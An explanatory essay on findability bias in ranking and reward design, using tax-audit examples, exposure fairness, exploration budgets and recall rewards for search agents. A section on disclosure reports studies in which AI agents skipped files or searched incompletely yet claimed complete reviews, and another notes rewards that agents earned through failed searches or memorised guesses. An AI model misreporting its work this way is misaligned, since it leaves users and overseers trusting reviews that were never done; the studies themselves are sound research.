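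The new reward is also noisier. In about 11% of rounds, ten checks of large frauds prove none of them, and the small frauds look better. A system that learns from only a few rounds could settle on small frauds by bad luck. If it then lists no large frauds, it never gets the reward for one, so training can't correct the mistake.

Language models can acquire a similar bias from the tasks developers choose to train them on. *Verifiable rewards* come from a program that checks each answer, for example by running code against tests. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that mathematics and code give clear right-or-wrong signals at scale, while ethical questions have no answer that a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever possible, and does so for most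 of its own. This advice is sensible because a learned judge is easier to fool than a test, but following it means choosing training tasks partly by how easy their answers are to confirm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

### A penalty on the findability gap

A developer can also penalize the bias directly, by subtracting an amount that grows with the findability gap (the share of easy items listed minus the share of hard items of equal value):

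objective = expected value − λ × max(0, gap − *g*)

Here *g* is the largest gap the developer will accept without a penalty, and λ is the price of each percentage point above it.

Suppose the training data include ten known frauds, each worth $10,000 if an inspector can prove it, and the software can list only five of them. It estimates the chances of proof at 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 70% for the five easy frauds, and at 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% for the five hard ones. With no penalty, it lists the five easy ones.

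When *g* is zero, the software makes more swaps as the penalty rises. Replacing the weakest easy fraud with the strongest hard one costs an estimated $1,000 and narrows the gap by 40 points, so the software makes that swap once the penalty exceeds $25 a point. The second swap costs $2,500 and narrows the gap by another 40 points, so it requires a penalty above $62.50 a point. The third costs $4,000 and removes only the last 20 points, so it requires a penalty above $200 a point.

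| Penalty per point | Easy and hard frauds listed | Gap | Expected recovery if the estimates are right | Expected recovery if every hard fraud's chance is really 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $25 | 5 and 0 | 100 points | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $25 to $62.50 | 4 and 1 | 60 points | $39,000 | $41,000 |
| $62.50 to $200 | 3 and 2 | 20 points | $36,500 | $40,500 |
| Above $200 | 2 and 3 | −20 points | $32,500 | $38,500 |

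If the estimates are right, the penalty only loses money. It helps when the software underrates hard frauds, but even then a high penalty does more harm than good. The best list in the last column still has a gap of 60 points, because most of the easy frauds are the better use of an inspector's time. The right setting for *g* is therefore the gap that the ranking rule would produce with accurate estimates.

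An office that knew this gap exactly would also know the correct chances and could fix the estimates directly. The penalty is more useful when random audits or planted cases show that the software misses too many hard-to-find frauds, but nobody can tell which estimates are wrong.

Another option is to maximize expected value while capping the gap at *g*. In the example, a cap of 60 points gives the same list as a penalty of $25 to $62.50. A cap is easier to explain to an overseer because it doesn't assign a dollar value to each point. But the software has to meet the cap however much expected value it loses, while a penalty lets it accept a wider gap when the swaps would lose too much.

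Both versions need a set of known frauds, some easy and some hard to find, with the value of each. If the set is small, the software may learn to recognize those hard cases and still miss others. The penalty also has to apply to the final list, unlike several of the fairness constraints that failed in Black's study.

### Weighting items by their chance of being seen

Past finds contain too few hard items because people rarely checked them. *Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects for this by dividing each observed item's value by *q*, the chance that anyone would have observed it:

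estimated total value = Σ v_i / q_i

An item with a 2% chance of being seen counts 50 times, because for every such item in the records, there are on average 49 others like it that nobody saw.

Suppose there are 100 easy frauds, each with a 50% chance of being checked, and 100 hard ones of the same value, each with a 2% chance. If every check succeeds, inspectors find about 50 easy frauds and two hard ones, and a model trained on those records would treat hard frauds as rare. Weighting counts each easy find twice and each hard find 50 times, which restores the true total of 100 each.

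The weighted total is correct on average but unreliable in any one year. Inspectors would find no hard frauds about 13% of the time, making the estimate zero, and four or more about 14% of the time, making it at least 200.

*Clipping* makes the estimate steadier by replacing any chance *q* below a threshold τ with τ itself, so that each item counts 1/max(τ, *q*) times. With τ at 0.1, each hard fraud in the example counts 10 times instead of 50. The typical random error falls from 70 frauds to 14, but the average estimate also falls, from 100 to 20. Clipping therefore brings back some of the bias against the items that are hardest to find.

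Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, developed this method for search engines that learn from clicks. Users look at the top results more often, so a click on the tenth result is stronger evidence of relevance than a click on the first. The researchers simulated clicks on documents that human judges had already rated. An ordinary ranking method barely improved with more clicks, while the weighted version approached the quality of a ranker trained on the judges' full ratings. With few clicks, the ordinary method did better, though clipping improved the weighted one.

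A seven-day experiment on a working search engine for scientific articles estimated the chance that users look at a result in each position. It swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21, then compared clicks on the same document in both positions. The weighted ranker that used these estimates did significantly better than the engine's hand-tuned one. The estimates don't have to be exact. In the simulations, overestimating small chances did little damage, but underestimating them could be harmful because it gave a few items enormous weights.

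The method fails completely if an item has no chance of being found. For example, if inspectors have never opened a return with subsidiaries, there are no findings from such returns to weight.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) applies the idea to AI research agents. An agent that finds supporting evidence early may look for more of the same and stop before it reaches the opposing evidence. The paper's method scores each document from −1 to 1 according to which side it supports, and estimates the average score of a collection from the few documents the agent read. A model first predicts every document's score. The method then corrects the average prediction using the model's errors on the documents the agent read, weighting each error by the inverse of the agent's chance of reading that document.

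On 200 questions from systematic reviews, with four searches each, averaging the documents read gave a mean error of 0.174. The full correction increased the error to 0.189 because the estimates varied widely with so few documents. Applying only about 55% of the correction reduced the error to 0.158. If the agent could never have reached some of the documents, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. This range is 0.4 wide when a fifth of the documents are unreachable. The method requires a log of the agent's chance of choosing each document. Xiao and colleagues used it to audit agents, not to train them.

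### Exposure in proportion to merit

The next approach guarantees good items a share of people's attention. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) define an item's *exposure* as the average attention its positions receive, and require that two groups get exposure in proportion to their merit:

exposure(A) / merit(A) = exposure(B) / merit(B)

In one of their examples, an employer sees a ranked list of six applicants. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by score puts all the men first. Because attention falls quickly down a list, the women get about 45% less exposure under the paper's formula, even though their average score is only 0.03 lower. The paper's text gives the exposure gap as 30%.

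No single ranking can satisfy the constraint, so the method finds a mixture of rankings and shows different ones to different users. When the candidates are this similar, the constraint barely reduces the ranking's usefulness. Even a stricter rule that gave both groups equal exposure reduced it by less than half a percent.

To use the method against findability bias, a developer would put easy-to-find items in one group and hard-to-find items in the other. Two papers have already built similar constraints into training. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) combines a measure of unequal exposure with inverse-propensity weighting of clicks. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) uses a one-sided version, which only stops items with more merit from getting more than their share of exposure.

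Proportional exposure makes sense for applicants, sellers or authors, who have a claim to be seen. Singh and Joachims point out that books in a library have a much weaker claim. Nobody has a claim to be audited, and proportional exposure would be a wasteful way to choose audits. If the tax office divided ten equally expensive checks in proportion to expected recovery, about a third would go to large frauds, and it would recover about $19,200 on average, compared with $40,000 under the ranking rule.

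The method also requires a merit value for every item, including items nobody has looked at. Singh and Joachims assume that the true values are available and leave the estimation to other methods. Even if these values are exact, the constraint doesn't guarantee a fair result, because equal exposure at different times or to different users can bring unequal benefits. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) shows that under proportional exposure, some items could still gain a lot by trading places with others.

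### An exploration budget

All these methods work better if the system sometimes checks items it wouldn't otherwise choose. An *exploration budget* reserves a fixed share of the checks for this. In the simplest version, ε-greedy, the system picks a share ε of the items it checks at random and the rest by highest predicted value.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested several versions of a program that chooses which tax returns to audit, using data from the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. The program was meant to recover as much tax as possible and to estimate the average adjustment across all returns, which shows how much tax is missing overall. Each simulated year, it chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, at random for the first two years. It received the audit results a year later and used them to retrain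 its model, a random forest that predicted the dollar adjustment.

The researchers compared four main approaches:

- **Greedy** selection always takes the highest predictions.
- **ε-greedy** adds some random choices.
- **Optimistic** selection adds a bonus for uncertainty, so a return ranks higher if the trees in the forest disagree about it.
- **Adaptive bin sampling**, their own method, groups returns by predicted value and draws more often from the higher groups, but gives every return some chance. It then weights the results by the inverse of those chances.

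The table shows results for the best settings of each, averaged over 20 runs. Bias is the average error in the estimated adjustment, and spread is how much that estimate varied between runs.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| ε-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
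| Adaptive bin sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Exploration cost little revenue. Apart from all-random selection, the methods had overlapping confidence intervals for revenue, and the largest shortfall from greedy selection was about 7%. Making 10% of the choices random cut the bias in the estimate by more than half.

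But exploration didn't raise revenue either. Greedy selection found the most tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it avoided getting stuck because audit results vary so much, and the mix of returns changes so much from year to year, that it explores by accident. The test also favoured greedy selection, because the program started with two years of random audits and chose from returns the IRS had already sampled at random, so it never faced a kind of return missing from its records. The researchers warn that accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population.

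Adaptive bin sampling is unbiased, but its individual estimates are often far off. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 25% for its steadier version, 19% for greedy selection and 10% for ε-greedy. An agency that needs one good estimate this year might therefore prefer ε-greedy. Henderson and colleagues favor unbiased methods because many public agencies must publish estimates that aren't systematically wrong, and because bias doesn't average out over the years.

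How much exploration is acceptable depends on how it affects people. A news site can show readers a few unfamiliar articles with little harm. An army can explore by sending drones to observe places it rarely watches, but not by choosing targets at random.

### Rewards for complete answer sets

Most rewards for AI search agents encourage them to find one answer and stop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives several examples of rewards that compare the agent's answer with a single correct one. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that rewarding only exact matches didn't teach agents to search well. In a third of the cases where a three-billion-parameter model failed to retrieve the answer, it had shown at least one of three faulty search habits.

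Some recent agents train on complete sets instead. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, reward a document-finding agent partly with the F-score, which combines precision *P* (the share of returned documents that are relevant) and recall *R*:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. Jiang and colleagues use β = 2, which favors recall. Suppose one list has 90% precision and 50% recall, and another has 45% precision and 90% recall. The first scores higher with β = 1 (0.64 against 0.60), and the second scores higher with β = 2 (0.75 against 0.55).

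Three other terms in their reward matter here. The first adds points for every relevant document the agent came across. The second, meant to stop agents from dropping good documents, subtracts points if the agent found evidence for the answer but left it out of the final list. The third subtracts points for extra turns.

The trained 20-billion-parameter agent averaged 73% recall across eight benchmarks, 11.4 points above the next-best open agent. This gain can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the researchers also gave the agent software that tracked what it had read and which documents it had chosen.

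In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20,000 tasks that each ask for a table of facts. A lead agent divides the work among others that search in parallel, and all share one reward based on how well the table matches the correct one. On a separate benchmark, the trained system had an F-score of 40.0% for individual table entries, compared with 31.2% for the untrained model in a similar team. The trained system got the entire table right only 0.4% of the time.

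A recall reward requires someone to know every correct answer in advance, which is rarely possible outside a benchmark. *SeedER* (2026) tests a reward that avoids this requirement. The agent may propose up to 20 answers, and its reward is the number of correct ones divided by 20, so a grader only has to check the proposed answers. Average recall was close to that of an agent trained with a true recall reward, though results varied more between runs. The reward also doesn't measure how many correct answers the agent missed.

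Partial credit can also cause problems. *InfoAgent* (2025) added a bonus for finding the people, places or things needed to reach an answer. The measured reward rose as the bonus grew, but partly because failed searches could now earn the bonus. The bonus was also given only at the end of the search, so the step that found something useful got no clear credit.

Changing the reward may matter less than filling gaps in the data. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), agents trained on an incomplete version of Wikipedia scored two to six points lower than agents trained on a repaired one. This difference was larger than the difference between training algorithms. On about 10% of the training questions, agents may also have been rewarded for guessing correctly from memory instead of searching successfully, which could teach a model to rely on what it already knows.

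All these rewards treat relevant items alike, however important they are. Weighting recall by each item's importance would fix this, at least in fields where someone can say in advance which answers matter most.

### Training agents to report what they did not search

A user can make up for an incomplete search if the agent discloses the gap. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fit within their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

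Agents often behave the same way in exhaustive searches. In *MExAS*, GPT-6.1-Sol had to find every contradiction among 290,956 pairs of statements and passages. It wrote rules to look for obvious signs, such as negations and mismatched numbers. It saw only about 1% of the pairs itself and found 18% of the contradictions. Across all tasks, agents using OpenAI's Codex finished 184 of 200 runs without acknowledging that the search was incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 searched much more thoroughly, yet in 72 of 100 runs it said its results might be incomplete.

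Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be partly to blame. A grader who sees only the final report may score an honest admission below a false claim of completeness, so training would penalise honesty. They didn't test this explanation. They note that OpenAI tried to reduce its o3 model's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

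The researchers recommend checking the agent's report against a log of what it did. A reward could use the same comparison:

reward = value found − *m* × max(0, share claimed − share read)

The training objective would not penalise an agent for saying that it read only 40 of 100 files, but would penalise it for the other 60 if it claimed to have read them all. The developer has to define "read" carefully, because a reward based on files opened would encourage skimming. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

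Training shouldn't reward disclosure so highly that the agent stops searching early and just reports what it couldn't find. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate the climate impact of producing argan oil. After one failed search for energy data, it used figures for rapeseed and coconut instead. It listed this among its limitations, but the result was still poor. *DeepSearchQA* distinguishes between an agent that hasn't found something yet and one that has good reason to think it doesn't exist. In a useful report, the agent would say which applies.

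### Rewards for obscurity

Penalising a recommender for ignoring hard-to-find items can end up rewarding it for choosing worthless ones. Singh and Joachims give an example with their stricter rule, which requires equal exposure regardless of merit. In a slightly altered version of the job example, the three women score 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, but the rule produces the same mixture of rankings as before. Roughly every second result is then nearly irrelevant, and the ranking loses more than a fifth of its usefulness.

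The gap penalty avoids this only if the developer can tell which hard-to-find items are valuable. If the software wrongly puts trivial frauds in the same value group as serious ones, it can close the gap by surfacing trivial ones. The developer can limit the damage by rewarding value only after an inspector confirms it, so that obscure but worthless items earn no reward. Comparing total recovery with and without the penalty in a random sample of returns also limits the damage. If the penalty lowers recovery in that sample, it is probably too high or relies on bad value estimates.

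### Overestimated values

Rewarding value also draws a system toward items whose value it has overestimated. Suppose software chooses which of 1,000 tax returns to audit, and auditing any of them would recover $1,000 on average. The software's estimates are typically off by $500 for 900 of the returns and by $10,000 for the other 100, which belong to complicated companies. If it lists the 20 returns with the highest estimates, almost certainly all 20 will belong to those companies. Their estimates will average about $15,000, but the audits will recover an average of $1,000 each.

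The optimistic method in the IRS experiment had a problem of this kind. It chose people with higher incomes than greedy selection did, but found no more tax. Henderson and colleagues attribute this to larger prediction errors at high incomes, which increased the uncertainty bonus for those returns. They add that the audits may miss evasion by rich people, so some of those choices could have been better than they looked.

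The usual remedy for an uncertain estimate is to pull it toward an average. Software usually has the least data on hard items, so it would pull their estimates furthest. Pulling a large company's estimate toward the average for all taxpayers may therefore restore the findability bias. The average for large companies is a better choice, provided the tax office has audited enough of them at random.

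### False alarms

Hard items fail more checks, and each failed check can burden someone who did nothing wrong. The objective can include that harm. If *h* is the harm done by a fruitless audit, an item's expected worth becomes

*p* × *v* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

minus the cost of the check. In the tax example, a small fraud is then worth $900 − 0.1*h* and a large one $4,000 − 0.8*h*. If the checks cost the same, the large frauds remain the better choice unless a fruitless audit does more than about $4,430 of harm. This assumes that everyone whose audit proves nothing is innocent, so it overstates the harm if some are guilty people whom the inspector couldn't catch.

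Exploration adds false alarms. In the IRS experiment, random audits found nothing 53.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for greedy selection. Making 60 of 600 audits random would therefore add about ten fruitless audits a year. That seems a small burden for learning what the other 540 miss, but the ten people who bear it get nothing in return. An agency could pay them for their time, or limit the random checks to records it already holds.

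A penalty for harm doesn't suit every field. In military targeting, each attack has to be proportionate by itself, so the limit on harm must be a strict condition that no reward can outweigh.

### Who decides what counts as value

Every formula that uses *v* requires someone to decide what an item is worth. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) notes that people's idea of merit depends on their worldview and on what they mean by equal opportunity. The IRS could define value as overclaimed credits or as all unpaid tax, and Elzayn and colleagues found that this choice reversed the racial gap in audits.

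Counting confirmations doesn't avoid the decision, since it values every case equally, which few people would defend if they had to write it down.

People can also agree on a shortlist without agreeing on exact values. In the tax example with equal costs, the large frauds come first as long as each is worth more than $4,500, so someone who values them at $8,000 would choose the same ten returns as someone who values them at $50,000. A developer can recalculate the shortlist under each proposed set of values and show the office's leaders, or the legislature that funds the office, which items change. They can then concentrate on the disagreements that affect who gets audited.
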